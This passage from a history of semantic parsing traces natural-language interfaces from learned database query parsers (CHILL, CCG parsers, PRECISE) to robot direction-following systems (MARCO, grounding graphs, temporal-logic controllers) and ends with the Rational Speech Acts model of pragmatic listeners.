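Adapting hand-written database interfaces to a new subject took a lot of work. According to Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, a grammar like LADDER's typically took months of a programmer's time for each database. Microsoft's commercial English Query still took an undergraduate more than 15 hours to adapt to each database. Hand-written interfaces were also difficult to extend to more complex sentences, as Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011) note in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*.

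To build a parser that learns, people collect example questions and attach the correct query to each, instead of writing rules for every way of asking a question. The program then finds rules for turning questions into queries. If it cannot handle some phrasing, people can add examples of it. Statistical methods of this kind were spreading through language processing in the 1990s, and researchers hoped they would succeed with database questions where hand-written grammars had not.

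### CHILL and the geography questions

Much of this research used one small database. UT Austin's *Welcome to Geoquery!* describes it as about 800 facts on United States geography, with 880 English questions and a formal query for each. The questions average eight or nine words and use only 280 different words between them. One of them is "What is the highest point in Florida?", for which the query is

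```
answer(A, highest(A, (place(A), loc(A,B), const(B, stateid(florida)))))
```

or, in words, find the highest A such that A is a place located in B, and B is the state of Florida.

Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, used such pairs to train a program called CHILL. It learns to control a shift-reduce parser, which reads a sentence from left to right and keeps its unfinished pieces in a stack. At each point the parser can either add the next word to the stack or combine pieces already there. CHILL begins with a parser that allows far too many of these actions, so it can reach the right query for a question but also many wrong ones. It then looks for conditions that distinguish when an action leads towards the right query from when it does not, and adds them to the parser as rules. Learning logical rules from examples in this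 way is called inductive logic programming.

The parsers that CHILL learned did better on the geography questions than an existing program with hand-written rules. But people still had to supply a dictionary that linked words such as "highest" to the symbols used in the queries. A later program learned such a dictionary, and CHILL performed almost as well with it as with the one people had supplied.

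### From words to a query

Zettlemoyer and Collins (2005), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, made learning the dictionary the main part of the task. They used combinatory categorial grammar, which puts most of the grammar into the dictionary itself. Each entry gives a word's meaning and a category that specifies what the word can combine with. These entries are enough for the question "What states border Texas?":

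```
what      (S/(S\NP))/N     λf.λg.λx. f(x) ∧ g(x)
states    N                λx. state(x)
border    (S\NP)/NP        λx.λy. borders(y, x)
Texas     NP               texas
```

S stands for a sentence, N for a noun and NP for a noun phrase. A category of the form A/B describes something that will become an A once it finds a B on its right, and A\B describes something that needs the B on its left. In the meanings, λ marks a blank to fill in and ∧ means "and", so `λx. state(x)` is a test that anything passes if it is a state. The parser combines the entries in three steps:

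1. "Border" needs a noun phrase on its right and finds "Texas". Filling its first blank gives `λy. borders(y, texas)`, a test for things that border Texas. The category is now S\NP, a sentence that lacks only its subject.
2. "What" needs a noun on its right and finds "states". The result is `λg.λx. state(x) ∧ g(x)`, which still has a blank for a second test.
3. "What states" needs a phrase of category S\NP on its right, and "border Texas" is one. Filling the blank gives `λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)`, with the category S.

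The final expression picks out everything that is a state and borders Texas. Running it on the database returns New Mexico, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana.

The training examples contain only the question and its logical form, so the program has to work out the dictionary entries. It starts with the names of places in the database and a few general words such as "what". For each training example, it uses ten hand-written templates to break the logical form into possible word meanings, then pairs every word and phrase in the sentence with each meaning. The sentence "Utah borders Idaho" has six words and phrases, counting the whole sentence, and the templates extract six possible meanings from `borders(utah, idaho)`. That makes 36 candidate entries, including incorrect ones such as "borders" as a name for Idaho. The correct analysis needs three of the 36.

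To remove the bad entries, the program parses each training sentence with all its candidates and keeps only those that appear in the highest-scoring analysis with the correct logical form. It then adjusts the weights of the surviving entries and repeats both steps. An entry that treats "borders" as a relation between places gains weight because it helps with many sentences, while one that treats it as Idaho can help with very few. On the geography questions, this reduced the average number of candidates per training example from 393.8 to 5.1.

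The weights also decide between competing analyses of a new sentence. If *S* is now the whole sentence, *L* a logical form and *T* the series of steps that produces it, the probability of a derivation is

$$P(L,T \mid S;\theta)=\frac{e^{f(L,T,S)\cdot\theta}}{\sum_{(L',T')}e^{f(L',T',S)\cdot\theta}}$$

Here *f* lists how many times the derivation uses each dictionary entry, and θ lists the entries' weights. The scores work as in Liang's toy grammar for "largest", with dictionary entries in place of rules. Several derivations may lead to the same logical form, so the program adds their probabilities and returns the logical form with the highest total.

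These scores depend only on which entries a derivation uses, so an entry's weight is the same in every sentence. Suppose "New York" has one entry for the city, with a weight of 0.5, and one for the state, with a weight of 1.5. Wherever the grammar allows both in the same position, the state is *e* (about 2.7) times as probable as the city. The program will interpret "What is the population of New York?" as a question about the state, even if the user's last ten questions were all about cities.

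Zettlemoyer and Collins trained the program on 600 of the geography questions and tested it on the other 280. It produced a completely correct logical form for 222 of them (79.3%). Of the logical forms it produced, 96.25% were correct, which means it got about nine questions wrong and gave no answer to nearly fifty. It also got 111 of 140 test questions right in a second collection, about job advertisements.

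Most of the program's problems came from limited coverage. In development runs, it could not parse about 9% of its own training questions, because the hand-written templates could not produce the word entries those questions needed. One was "Through which states does the Mississippi run?", where "through" has moved to the front, away from "run". People no longer had to write entries for individual words, but the templates they wrote still limited what the program could learn.

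### How travellers ask for flights

Spoken requests are harder for a grammar to handle than carefully typed questions. The Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task gave researchers a shared collection of recorded requests to a flight database. Zettlemoyer and Collins mention several learning methods that others had tried on it. One needed a full parse tree for every training sentence, while two adapted techniques from machine translation, treating the formal query as a second language.

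The ATIS speakers left out small words and put phrases in unexpected places. A strict categorial grammar handles such sentences poorly because each word requires a particular kind of neighbour on a particular side. Liang and colleagues explain that its designers have to add either extra rules for combining words or many nearly identical entries for each word. When Zettlemoyer and Collins extended their parser in 2007, one addition let it treat "Boston" as "from Boston" when a speaker omitted the preposition.

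The convention is built in, but the parser learns its weight from examples. If a user asks for "Boston flights on Friday", a parser that has seen enough travellers give their starting point this way will look for flights that leave Boston. Someone in Boston who is waiting for a visitor would get the wrong list. The Toronto railway clerk program was designed to handle both departures and arrivals and could ask which the passenger meant, whereas the learned parser chooses the reading that scores higher.

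### Learning from answers alone

Only people who know a formal language can write logical forms for training questions, which made large collections expensive. Far more people can tell whether "New Mexico" is the right answer to "What is the largest state that borders Texas?" In *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (2010), Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a parser on such judgements. For each question, the program ran its best logical form on the database and received +1 if the answer was right or −1 if it was wrong. It then adjusted its weights and tried again. In the experiments, the feedback came from comparing each answer with a stored one rather than from a human teacher.

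Clarke and colleagues tried two ways of using the feedback. In the first, the program treated logical forms that had earned +1 as good examples and those that had earned −1 as bad ones. In the second, it ignored the logical forms that had earned −1 and trained on the assumption that one that had earned +1 was better than every other reading of the same question.

Clarke and colleagues' parser also depended less on having seen a particular sentence pattern. If the training questions contain "the capital of Texas" but never "Texas' capital", a parser limited to learned patterns may fail on the second phrase. But once a program has recognised the ideas of a capital and of Texas, the only sensible way to combine them is `capital(texas)`. Clarke and colleagues' parser considered every combination the query language permits and used the sentence's grammar only as a clue.

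Liang and colleagues also trained on questions and answers, but they let the program learn from any reading that gave the right answer, even if it was not yet the highest-scoring one. If *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *z* a logical form, the probability of an answer is the sum over all the logical forms that produce it:

$$p(y \mid x)=\sum_{z\ \text{that gives}\ y} p(z \mid x)$$

Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the correct answer. There are too many logical forms to try them all, so the program builds them from smaller pieces and keeps at most the best 100 candidates for each stretch of the sentence. At first every weight was zero, so the search had nothing to guide it, and only about 30% of the training questions had a surviving candidate that gave the right answer. The program learned from those questions, which improved its next search, and after a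 few rounds the figure rose to around 97%.

Clarke and colleagues trained their parser on 250 questions and tested it on another 250. It answered 73.2% correctly, or 80.4% when it had logical forms to learn from. Liang and colleagues' parser learned from answers alone and reached 84% on the same questions. But it started with some help, including a list of general words such as "most" and "not" and the information that nouns can refer to things like cities, states and rivers.

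A program can misinterpret a question and still answer it correctly. Suppose a training question asks for the most sparsely populated state, and the stored answer is Alaska. A logical form that looks for the lowest population density returns Alaska, but so does one that looks for the highest elevation, because Alaska also has the country's highest mountain. Training on this example rewards both. Liang and colleagues' trained parser almost always interpreted "sparse" as elevation. If a user asked it for the sparsest state bordering Idaho, it could answer Washington, which has Mount Rainier, when the correct answer is Wyoming. Because Washington does border Idaho, the user would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

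The program is wrong about the word itself, so better training data would prevent this error and a model of the speaker would not. Liang and colleagues improved the data for the questions about jobs. In the original database, nearly half of the correct queries found no matching jobs, so a wrong query that also found nothing would have counted as right. They replaced it with an artificial database of 100 jobs, in which every job had each possible employer, programming language and so on with a probability of 0.8. Two unrelated conditions, such as "at IBM" and "using Java", then give the same result for any one job with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and for all 100 jobs with probability 0.68¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. The artificial jobs can, unrealistically, have several employers at once, but a program that answers questions about them correctly has almost certainly found the right queries.

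Liang and colleagues also sorted the 34 errors from one development run by cause. Eight occurred because a separate program, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, mislabelled some of them. In seven cases, a word triggered the wrong symbol, as when the parser took "Mississippi" for the state in a question about the river. Ten more involved words or structures that the system could not handle, or words that it should have ignored. The remaining nine came from learning too much from common patterns. For example, the parser read "state of Nevada" as a request for states that border Nevada, because the training questions so often asked about borders. All of these are failures of coverage or ambiguity, but the list could hardly include anything else, since an error here meant an answer that differed from the stored one.

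### A program that declines to guess

Popescu and colleagues thought that users would not accept an interface that sometimes misunderstood them without warning. They compared it to a mouse that usually responds correctly to a click but occasionally sends the user to an apparently random place. Their program, PRECISE, does not learn from example questions. It answers a question only when it finds exactly one way to match the words to the database.

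PRECISE takes its vocabulary from the names in the database and adds synonyms from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary organised by meaning. The words of a question may match a table, a column or a value in a column. Setting aside words such as "the" and "a", a question is *semantically tractable* if the program can divide it into distinct words or phrases, including a question word such as "what", so that

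- every word belongs to exactly one of these units, and every unit matches a different item in the database;
- every unit that names a column goes with a value from that column, and the grammar of the sentence connects the two;
- every unit that names a table goes with a column or value from that table, again with a grammatical connection.

A speaker can name a value without naming its column. In "French restaurants", "French" is a value in the cuisine column.

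Popescu and colleagues work through the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" The database has a table of jobs with columns for description, company and platform. "Unix" can only be a platform, and "system" is a synonym for "platform". "HP" could be either a company or a platform. But the definition allows each column to appear only once, so if HP were the platform, there would be nowhere to put Unix. HP must therefore be the company. PRECISE finds such solutions with a standard algorithm for sending as much flow as possible through a network, in which each value in the question needs its own route. Taking HP as the company lets all three values through ("what" counts as one, standing for the job description), while taking it as the platform lets through only two. The resulting query is

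`SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM JOB WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix'`

When a question produces more than one valid query, PRECISE prompts the user to choose one. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", for example, "systems analyst" may be a job title, or "analyst" may be the title and "systems" the area of work. When there is no valid query, or the question contains an unknown word, PRECISE prompts the user to rephrase the question.

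The program was tested on several hundred questions about each of three databases. It classed 97% of the restaurant questions as tractable, 88% of the job questions and 77.5% of the geography questions. Every query it produced matched the one an expert had written by hand, so its precision was 100% and its recall, the share of all questions it answered, equalled the share that were tractable. English Query made many more mistakes, such as reading county names as city names. It also ignored parts of a question that it could not parse, as did a learning program from Raymond Mooney's group, which had built CHILL.

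Popescu and colleagues then collected 70 new questions for each database from graduate students at their university. The learning program's precision fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE still made no mistakes. A program that learns from examples picks up the conventions of the people who supplied them, and other people may talk differently. PRECISE was less vulnerable to this because it usually declined to answer questions with unfamiliar phrasing.

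They also proved that, for any tractable question, PRECISE finds all the valid interpretations and no invalid ones. The proof assumes that the vocabulary is right and that the parser has correctly identified which words belong together. If a word has two meanings and the vocabulary lists only one, PRECISE will treat an ambiguous question as unambiguous and answer it. The grammatical connections come from a statistical parser, which can also make mistakes. In a follow-up, *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues (2004) retrained that parser lightly to deal with its errors. The theorem also doesn't protect against out-of-date data. PRECISE may perfectly translate a question about which restaurants open on Sunday and still return one that is closed.

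The results on the geography questions show what different programs did when they were unsure:

| Program | Training | Test questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECISE, 2003 | none | several hundred | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Zettlemoyer and Collins, 2005 | 600 logical forms | 280 | 79.3% | about 3% | about 18% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2010 | 250 answers | 250 | 73.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
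| Liang and colleagues, 2011 | 600 answers | 280 | 91.4% | 8.6% | 0% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first two rows count correct queries and the last two count correct answers. (The program in the last row also had one hand-picked word for each symbol in the database. Without these words it got 87.9%.) Still, the most accurate program in the table answered every question and got about one in twelve wrong, with no warning to the user. That may be acceptable to somebody asking about rivers, but it is a poor result for somebody changing records or moving a robot arm.

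### Whose reading counted as correct

Parsers now learned much of how people phrase requests from examples, including habits that no designer had noticed, but they still had no model of the speaker. The parsers tested on GeoQuery treated each question on its own, so they lacked even the small record of the conversation that SHRDLU kept. Zettlemoyer and Collins left pronouns and incomplete follow-up questions for future work, although LIFER had handled simple follow-ups in the 1970s.

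The examples also reflected their annotators' judgement. One of the strongest entries that Zettlemoyer and Collins's program learned was for "the largest", which it took to mean largest in land area because the annotated queries used it that way. A user who asks for the largest state because she wants to know where most people live will get Alaska instead of California, and the test would score this as correct. "Largest" has more than one literal sense, so this can reasonably be called an ambiguity failure, but the right sense depends on what she wants the answer for.

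Popescu and colleagues suggest that PRECISE's queries probably captured what the users intended, since they matched an expert's queries. This inference is reasonable for most of the geography questions, which leave little room for a hidden purpose. Affolter, Stockinger and Bernstein (2019), in *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, examined 250 of them and found that about 88% needed only a simple filter, such as the cities in Virginia, or a search for the largest or smallest of something. None involved a date or a numerical range. The inference is weaker for the job questions. A job seeker who asks about HP jobs on a Unix system presumably wants posts that are still open and that he is qualified to fill. If the expert's query lists every such job in the table, a program that produces the same list is scored as correct, whether or not he can apply for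 any of them.

University students wrote the test questions, and they were not using the jobs database to find work or the geography database to plan a journey. Unlike the planners at White Plains, they could not report that a correct answer had been useless to them, and the researchers did not ask.

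## Spoken and written commands to robots, 2002–2020

A person who gives a robot directions usually has a use for the result, unlike the students who wrote those test questions, and anyone can check whether the robot arrived. Several robotics experiments could therefore score a program by comparing where the robot ended up with the place the speaker had in mind.

Commands to a robot are harder to carry out than questions about a database are to answer. A geography database lists its rivers exactly, but a robot has to work out from cameras and laser scans which shape in front of it is the pallet. A user can redo a bad query but can't undo the damage when a robotic forklift drops a crate. People also leave out steps because they are used to giving directions to other people. "Go down the brick hallway", for example, doesn't mention turning to face the hallway first.

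In an early project, Guido Bugmann and colleagues recorded people giving spoken directions through a tabletop model of a town centre. *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) reports that people reached the destination with 83% of these directions. When researchers translated the directions by hand into the robot's own commands, the robot completed 63% of the routes. When a program translated them, only 14% of its translations would have led the robot to its goal. Most of the loss came from translating the directions into commands, and much less from driving.

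### Directions that leave out steps

MacMahon and colleagues built a program called MARCO to follow written directions through unfamiliar buildings. Six people explored three virtual buildings, each a maze of hallways with patterned floors, pictures on the walls and a few pieces of furniture. They then typed from memory directions between pairs of places. Another 36 people followed the directions and rated them from 1 to 6. After the researchers removed duplicates, practice routes and empty answers, 682 sets of directions remained, averaging about 35 words each.

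MARCO turns each instruction into an action with conditions attached. "Turn to face the green hallway" becomes

`Turn(until=(object=Path, appear=Green, side=Front, dist=0:))`

which makes the robot keep turning until there is a green path in front of it at any distance. (The colon after the zero means that there is no upper limit.) Almost all the directions require four basic actions, and many require nothing else: turning, travelling along a path, checking a view against a description, and declaring that the robot has arrived.

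The conditions let MARCO supply missing steps. To travel along a path to a chair, a robot needs the path directly in front of it and the chair somewhere ahead. If either condition does not hold, MARCO plans actions to make it hold. For "Take the blue path to the chair", the result depends on where the robot is standing:

- If the blue path is straight ahead, the robot just travels along it.
- If the path leads off to one side, the robot turns and then travels.
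- If the path runs to both sides, the robot turns one way to look for the chair, turns around if it isn't there, and then travels.
- If the path crosses the hallway further on, the robot goes to the crossing first and then turns.

If the robot cannot see a blue path from where it stands, it moves through the building until it finds one. MARCO can also work around some gaps in its vocabulary. It has no entry for "futon", so it looks the word up in WordNet, finds the broader term "couch", and stops turning when it sees a couch. If it cannot interpret a phrase, it ignores that phrase and uses the rest of the sentence. This often works because people repeat themselves when they give directions.

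The researchers then switched off MARCO's ability to add unstated turns and moves. The table gives the share of routes that ended at the right place, grouped by how highly people had rated the directions.

| Average rating | People | MARCO | MARCO, stated actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 46% | 36% | 7% |
| 3.5 to 5 | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| Above 5 | 85% | 84% | 46% |
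| All directions | 69% | 61% | 28% |

MARCO completed 42% of the routes when it added unstated turns but not unstated moves, and 32% when it added moves but not turns. Even excellent directions often leave out necessary actions, since a program that carried out only the stated ones failed on more than half of these directions. MacMahon's 2007 dissertation, *Following natural language route instructions*, reports that MARCO reached 88% of human performance on the directions rated 4 or better, which were just over half of the total.

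The comparison favours MARCO in two ways. The researchers gave it hand-checked parses of every sentence, so its parser could not cause mistakes. It also received each view as a list of symbols such as "Easel" and "Butterfly", while people had to recognise an easel in a picture. The results are therefore better evidence about handling missing steps than about parsing sentences or recognising objects.

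On the best directions, MARCO did as well as people, so a model of the writer could have added little. On the worst, people succeeded about twice as often. They may have guessed what a confused writer meant, or they may just have been better at recovering from a wrong turn. The experiment doesn't show which. The share of routes that people completed varied across the six writers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. MARCO treated all six writers alike. A program that took account of who wrote the directions might have used these differences, for example by giving less weight to the word "left" from someone who often confused left and right.

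### Learning the same routes from examples

MARCO's designers wrote its rules by hand for these buildings. They also tuned the program on the same directions they used to test it, according to Chen and Mooney's *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations* (2011). Chen and Mooney's own program started with no dictionary or grammar and learned from sentences paired with the moves people made after reading them.

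The difficulty is that one set of moves fits many instructions. Someone who walks two steps and stops at a sofa may have read "walk forward twice" or "go to the sofa". The program first writes a plan that includes every landmark the follower would have seen on the way. It then deletes the details that no word in the sentence accounts for. To find out which words go with which details, it gives each pairing of a word or short phrase *w* with a piece of a plan *g* the score

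$$\text{Score}(w,g)=p(g\mid w)-p(g\mid \neg w)$$

If a sofa appears in 90% of the plans whose sentences contain "sofa" and in 10% of the others, the pairing scores 0.8. If a turn appears in 60% of the plans with "sofa" and 55% of the rest, that pairing scores only 0.05, and the program drops it for falling below the 0.4 threshold. A general-purpose learning parser then trains on the trimmed plans. MARCO's original execution module carries out the parser's output, so the part that fills in missing steps is still hand-written.

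Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, extended the categorial grammar that Zettlemoyer had used for geography questions. In their version, a command describes a set of actions. "Move forward twice to the chair" becomes

`λa. move(a) ∧ dir(a, forward) ∧ len(a, 2) ∧ to(a, ιx.chair(x))`

or, in words, any action *a* that is a move, goes forward, has length two and ends at the chair. The symbol ι stands for "the". If the robot can see several chairs, the program picks one by how near it is and whether it is in front.

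The table compares the programs on the original directions. A complete route averages about five sentences, and one mistake can ruin it.

| Follower | Single sentences | Complete routes |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ignores the words and imitates typical moves | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Chen and Mooney, trained on followers' moves | 54.4% | 16.2% |
| Chen and Mooney, trained on hand-written plans | 58.3% | 26.2% |
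| Artzi and Zettlemoyer | 65.3% | 31.9% |
| MARCO | 77.9% | 55.7% |
| People | not tested | 69.6% |

Seven years after MARCO, the best learned program in the table completed a little over half as many routes as MARCO had. Part of the gap arose because MARCO was tuned on the test data. A learned program would be much easier to move to another building or language.

Some of the directions were wrong because their writers had misremembered the building. Artzi and Zettlemoyer made a collection of only the accurate directions, which reduced the number of routes from 706 to 501. Of these, 431 required at least one unstated action. In development tests on this collection, their program completed 59.3% of the routes. When they stopped it from adding unstated actions, the figure fell to 38.5%, a smaller drop than MARCO's.

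The program did even worse when it could not try out its readings in the building while parsing, and completed only 31.5% of the routes. This check lets the full program take "chair" to mean a sofa when there is no chair in sight. SHRDLU had used the positions of blocks in much the same way to choose between readings of a sentence.

When an instruction allows several actions, the program also needs a way to choose one. "Go forward" could mean one step or five. Artzi and Zettlemoyer built in a convention that favors the shortest action with no unstated steps, so the robot moves one step.

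### Fitting words to a warehouse

Many directions through hallways need only a few kinds of action. Telling a robotic forklift to "put the pallet on the truck" calls for a longer movement that involves two objects and a place, and the robot may not be able to identify any of them with certainty. Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011) developed a method for such commands in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. The method, called Generalized Grounding Graphs, looks for the objects, places and movements that best fit the words.

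Parsing divides the command into nested parts:

```
EVENT  "put"
   OBJECT "the pallet"
   PLACE  "on"
      OBJECT "the truck"
```

Each part needs a grounding, written γ. The groundings here are a movement γ₁, an object γ₂, a place γ₃ and another object γ₄. Each part also has a variable φ, which is true if the grounding fits the words. The program connects these variables in a factor graph, a diagram that splits one large probability into smaller scores. Each score, or factor, depends on only a few of the variables:

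| Factor | Words | Groundings |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ₁ | "put" | the movement γ₁, the pallet γ₂ and the place γ₃ |
| Ψ₂ | "the pallet" | the object γ₂ |
| Ψ₃ | "on" | the place γ₃ and the truck γ₄ |
| Ψ₄ | "the truck" | the object γ₄ |

A different command produces a different graph. In "Go to the pallet on the truck", the phrase "on the truck" describes the pallet, so the factor for "on" connects the pallet directly to the truck.

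If Γ stands for all the groundings together and Φ for all the true-or-false variables, the program searches for

$$\arg\max_{\Gamma}\; p(\Phi=\text{True}\mid \text{command},\Gamma), \qquad p(\Phi\mid \text{command},\Gamma)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i \Psi_i$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each factor is *e* raised to a sum of learned weights, one for every feature that is present. A feature combines a word with a fact about the scene, for example that the word is "on" and that one object supports the other. There are 147,274 of these features. Because each factor contains only one φ, the result is a product of four probabilities, one for each part of the command.

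Suppose there is one pallet, a truck and a trailer in the yard, and that training has produced the following (invented) probabilities:

| Possible action | "the pallet" | "the truck" | "on" | "put" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pallet on the truck | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Set the pallet on the trailer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Set the pallet on the ground beside the truck | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

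The forklift puts the pallet on the truck. The trailer has the second-highest score, fairly close to the truck's, because people often use the two words loosely. A real yard allows far too many combinations to score, so the program keeps the best 20 candidates for each part. It chooses objects and places before it considers movements.

For training and testing, the researchers showed videos of a simulated forklift at work to 45 people online, who typed commands that would make an expert operator do the same thing. The 22 videos received an average of 13 commands each. The researchers then gave the program new commands, made videos of what the simulated forklift did, and asked other people whether the forklift was executing the command.

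| What the judges saw | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| The video for which someone had written the command | 91% |
| A random video | 11% |
| The program with random weights | 28% |
| The trained program, all test commands, command structure annotated by hand | 47% |
| The same, only the 30 commands with the highest probability | 63% |
| The trained program with its own parser, only its 30 most probable commands | 54% |

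The last two figures are each uncertain by 8 percentage points either way, so it is unclear how much automatic parsing hurts performance. The program did better when it assigned a higher probability to its actions, and Tellex and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this probability to decide when to ask for confirmation. That would help, but judges still rejected more than a third of the actions the program rated highest. These tests were all run in simulation, as were the experiments with MARCO. A real forklift with the same error rate would need somebody to approve nearly every move.

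The experiment also could not detect a purpose failure. The people who wrote the commands were describing a video and did not need the pallet moved, and the judges compared the forklift's actions only with the wording of the commands.

The method did not cover negation, conditions or words such as "every". It therefore could not handle "Don't pick up the pallet", a failure that could be serious if a real robot acted on the rest of the sentence. Learned parsers could fill some of these gaps. The parser that Matuszek and colleagues describe in *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands* could represent "while" and "the *n*th", and could follow directions without having a map beforehand.

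### Commands as formulas

Another group of researchers worked on commands that describe a robot's behaviour over time, including what it must never do. They express such commands in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **F** *p* means that *p* will be true at some point, and **G** *p* means that *p* is always true. A user who doesn't know the logic can write in structured English, a small set of fixed sentence patterns that each translate into a formula. This resembles the bargain that NLMenu offered database users, who gave up free wording and in return could not be misparsed. (Language models can now produce such formulas from freer English.)

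*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows how to turn a formula of this kind into a controller, the program that drives the robot. The method divides the building into regions and treats the task as a game between the robot and its surroundings. At each step, anything the user's assumptions allow can happen, such as a door closing, and the robot has to respond. If the robot can satisfy the formula under every permitted sequence of events, the method finds a strategy for doing so and connects it to the motors.

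The resulting controller is guaranteed to make the robot achieve the task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that this guarantee requires the user to supply a model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and the task itself. If the user assumes that every closed door eventually opens, and someone locks one permanently, the guarantee no longer applies.

It also applies only to the formula. Suppose a nurse wants a hospital robot to take medicine from the pharmacy to Ward 3 without going through the isolation room. She writes "Go to the pharmacy. Go to Ward 3. Never enter the isolation room." A direct translation is

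$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{pharmacy}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}\,\text{ward3}\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{isolation}$$

The robot starts in a corridor close to Ward 3. It visits the ward with nothing to deliver, goes back along the corridor, and stops at the pharmacy. The patient has no medicine, but every part of the formula is true because the robot has been to both the pharmacy and Ward 3 and has never entered the isolation room.

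The nurse had followed Grice's maxim of being orderly, and a human porter would have assumed that she meant the trips in the order she gave them. A designer can build the same assumption into the translation, so that her first two sentences become

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\text{pharmacy}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\text{ward3})$$

which requires a visit to Ward 3 once the robot has reached the pharmacy. This convention would correct the order for every user. It would not help if the patient had moved to Ward 5 that morning. The robot would then carry out the improved formula perfectly and deliver the medicine to the wrong ward. To prevent that, it would need to know which patient the medicine was for, and where that patient was.

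Sometimes no controller can satisfy the formula. If the only way to Ward 3 is through the isolation room, the nurse's instructions conflict with the layout of the building. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that accepts commands in natural language and builds a controller when one exists. When none exists, the system briefly explains why, so that the user can revise the command. The paper's examples also involve a robot assistant in a hospital. In the nurse's case, a good explanation would mention the ban on the isolation room and the trip to Ward 3, but not the pharmacy, which is not part of the conflict.

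This is much better than the bare refusals that frustrated users of database interfaces, and it doesn't require a theory of what the nurse is trying to do. But it detects only commands that the robot cannot carry out. The robot could easily satisfy her original formula, so there was nothing to report.

### When the goal decides the missing step

MacMahon and colleagues write that a follower has to infer the director's intentions, and that this may mean overriding the directions as given. Their example is a set of directions that leaves the robot facing a dead end and then sends it forward. MARCO can handle such cases because of another built-in convention, that every writer wants the robot in position for the next instruction.

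Changing the speaker's goal while keeping the words and the scene the same is one way to tell what kind of knowledge a robot needs to fill in a step the command leaves out. A robot told to go down the brick hallway has to face the hallway first, whether the speaker wants it to fetch a parcel or inspect the floor, so knowledge of hallways and of how the robot moves is enough to supply that step.

Suppose a supervisor says "Put the tire pallet on the truck", but the truck has room for only one pallet and already holds a pallet of boxes. If the boxes have just arrived, the forklift should take them off and load the tires. If they are about to go out to a customer, it should leave them there and find out whether another truck is available. The command and the yard are the same in both cases. A planner like SHRDLU's would remove the boxes each time, because it treats an occupied space only as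 an obstacle to its goal.

The forklift could get this right without guessing what the supervisor wants. The warehouse's records might list where the boxes are going, or the robot might follow a rule to ask before moving anything not named in the command. Under that rule, SHRDLU would also have asked before it moved the green block. Asking would have been a nuisance on a table of toys, but it seems reasonable for a pallet that weighs half a tonne. The drawback is that the robot must ask every time something is in the way, and some later researchers tried to reduce the number of questions by having robots infer the speaker's goal.

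## Literal interpreters compared with ones that reason about the speaker, 2012–2026

A robot that guesses why a supervisor wants a pallet moved may avoid having to ask her a question, or it may move the wrong pallet. Measuring how much such guesses help or hurt requires running two interpreters on the same commands, one that models the speaker and one that does not. Researchers have made several such comparisons since 2012, when Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published a short mathematical account of how listeners reason about speakers, an approach called Rational Speech Acts.

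### The blue cube and the blue pyramid

Suppose a table holds a blue cube, a blue pyramid and a green cube. A speaker wants one of them and may use only one word: "blue", "green", "cube" or "pyramid". She says "blue". A literal listener, which uses only the meanings of words, considers the two blue objects equally likely. A person might reason that anyone who wanted the pyramid would probably have said "pyramid", which fits nothing else, so the speaker more likely wants the blue cube.

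Three equations capture this reasoning. For an object *o* and a word *w*, they are

$$L_0(o\mid w)\propto \text{fit}(w,o)\,p(o)$$

$$S(w\mid o)\propto \big(L_0(o\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{\alpha}$$

$$L_1(o\mid w)\propto S(w\mid o)\,p(o)$$

*L*₀ is the literal listener, *S* the speaker and *L*₁ the pragmatic listener. The sign ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. The fit is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if it isn't. The prior *p*(*o*) is the probability, before the speaker says anything, that she wants the object. *p*(*w*) can make some words less likely, for instance those that take more effort. The exponent α, called the rationality, sets how strongly the speaker prefers the words that work best.

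With equal priors, no word costs and α = 1, the literal listener's probabilities are

| Word | Blue cube | Blue pyramid | Green cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "cube" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "pyramid" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing each column by its total gives the probability that the speaker chooses each word. For the blue cube, she says "blue" half the time and "cube" half the time. For the blue pyramid, the column adds up to 3/2, so she says "blue" a third of the time and "pyramid" two thirds. The pragmatic listener then compares how often she would say "blue" for each object, which is 1/2 for the cube and 1/3 for the pyramid. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 for the cube and 0.4 for the pyramid. If α is 3, the speaker calls the pyramid "blue" only one time in nine, and the listener's probability for the cube rises to about 0.82.

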